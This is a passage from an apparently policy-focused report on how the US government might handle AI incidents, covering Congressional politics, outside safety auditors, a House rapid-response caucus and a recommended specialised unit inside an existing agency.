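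This would prevent a new department from having to supervise companies before it had any experts. It would also give those companies a strong reason to support the department's funding. But recruitment could take a long time because the federal government hires slowly. Opponents of AI could also prolong the pause by blocking appointments.

These proposals are unlikely to pass easily. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but President Trump has resisted measures that might hold back the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The accord he signed with AI companies in September is voluntary. His Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. Auditors could find weaknesses before an incident, but they could not order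 a company to stop its agents.

Lau and colleagues also cite a report that some incoming committee leaders in Congress are lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it could take over part of their work. More than two dozen House members have formed a caucus that plans to act as a "rapid-response body" when AI systems malfunction or are compromised. The caucus could help Congress understand an incident, but its members cannot contain one, and their questions could take up the time of engineers who are trying to contain it.

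The best evidence favours a specialised unit inside an existing agency, with its own technical leaders and a protected budget. The unit could start with the agency's legal powers and offices while it recruits people who understand AI. Congress would have to protect the unit's decisions from officials whose job is to promote the industry. CISA could continue to take reports from victims, and the unit could compare them with developers' records. To avoid repeating FEMA's experience, Congress should leave existing emergency duties where they are until the new unit has handled a realistic exercise.
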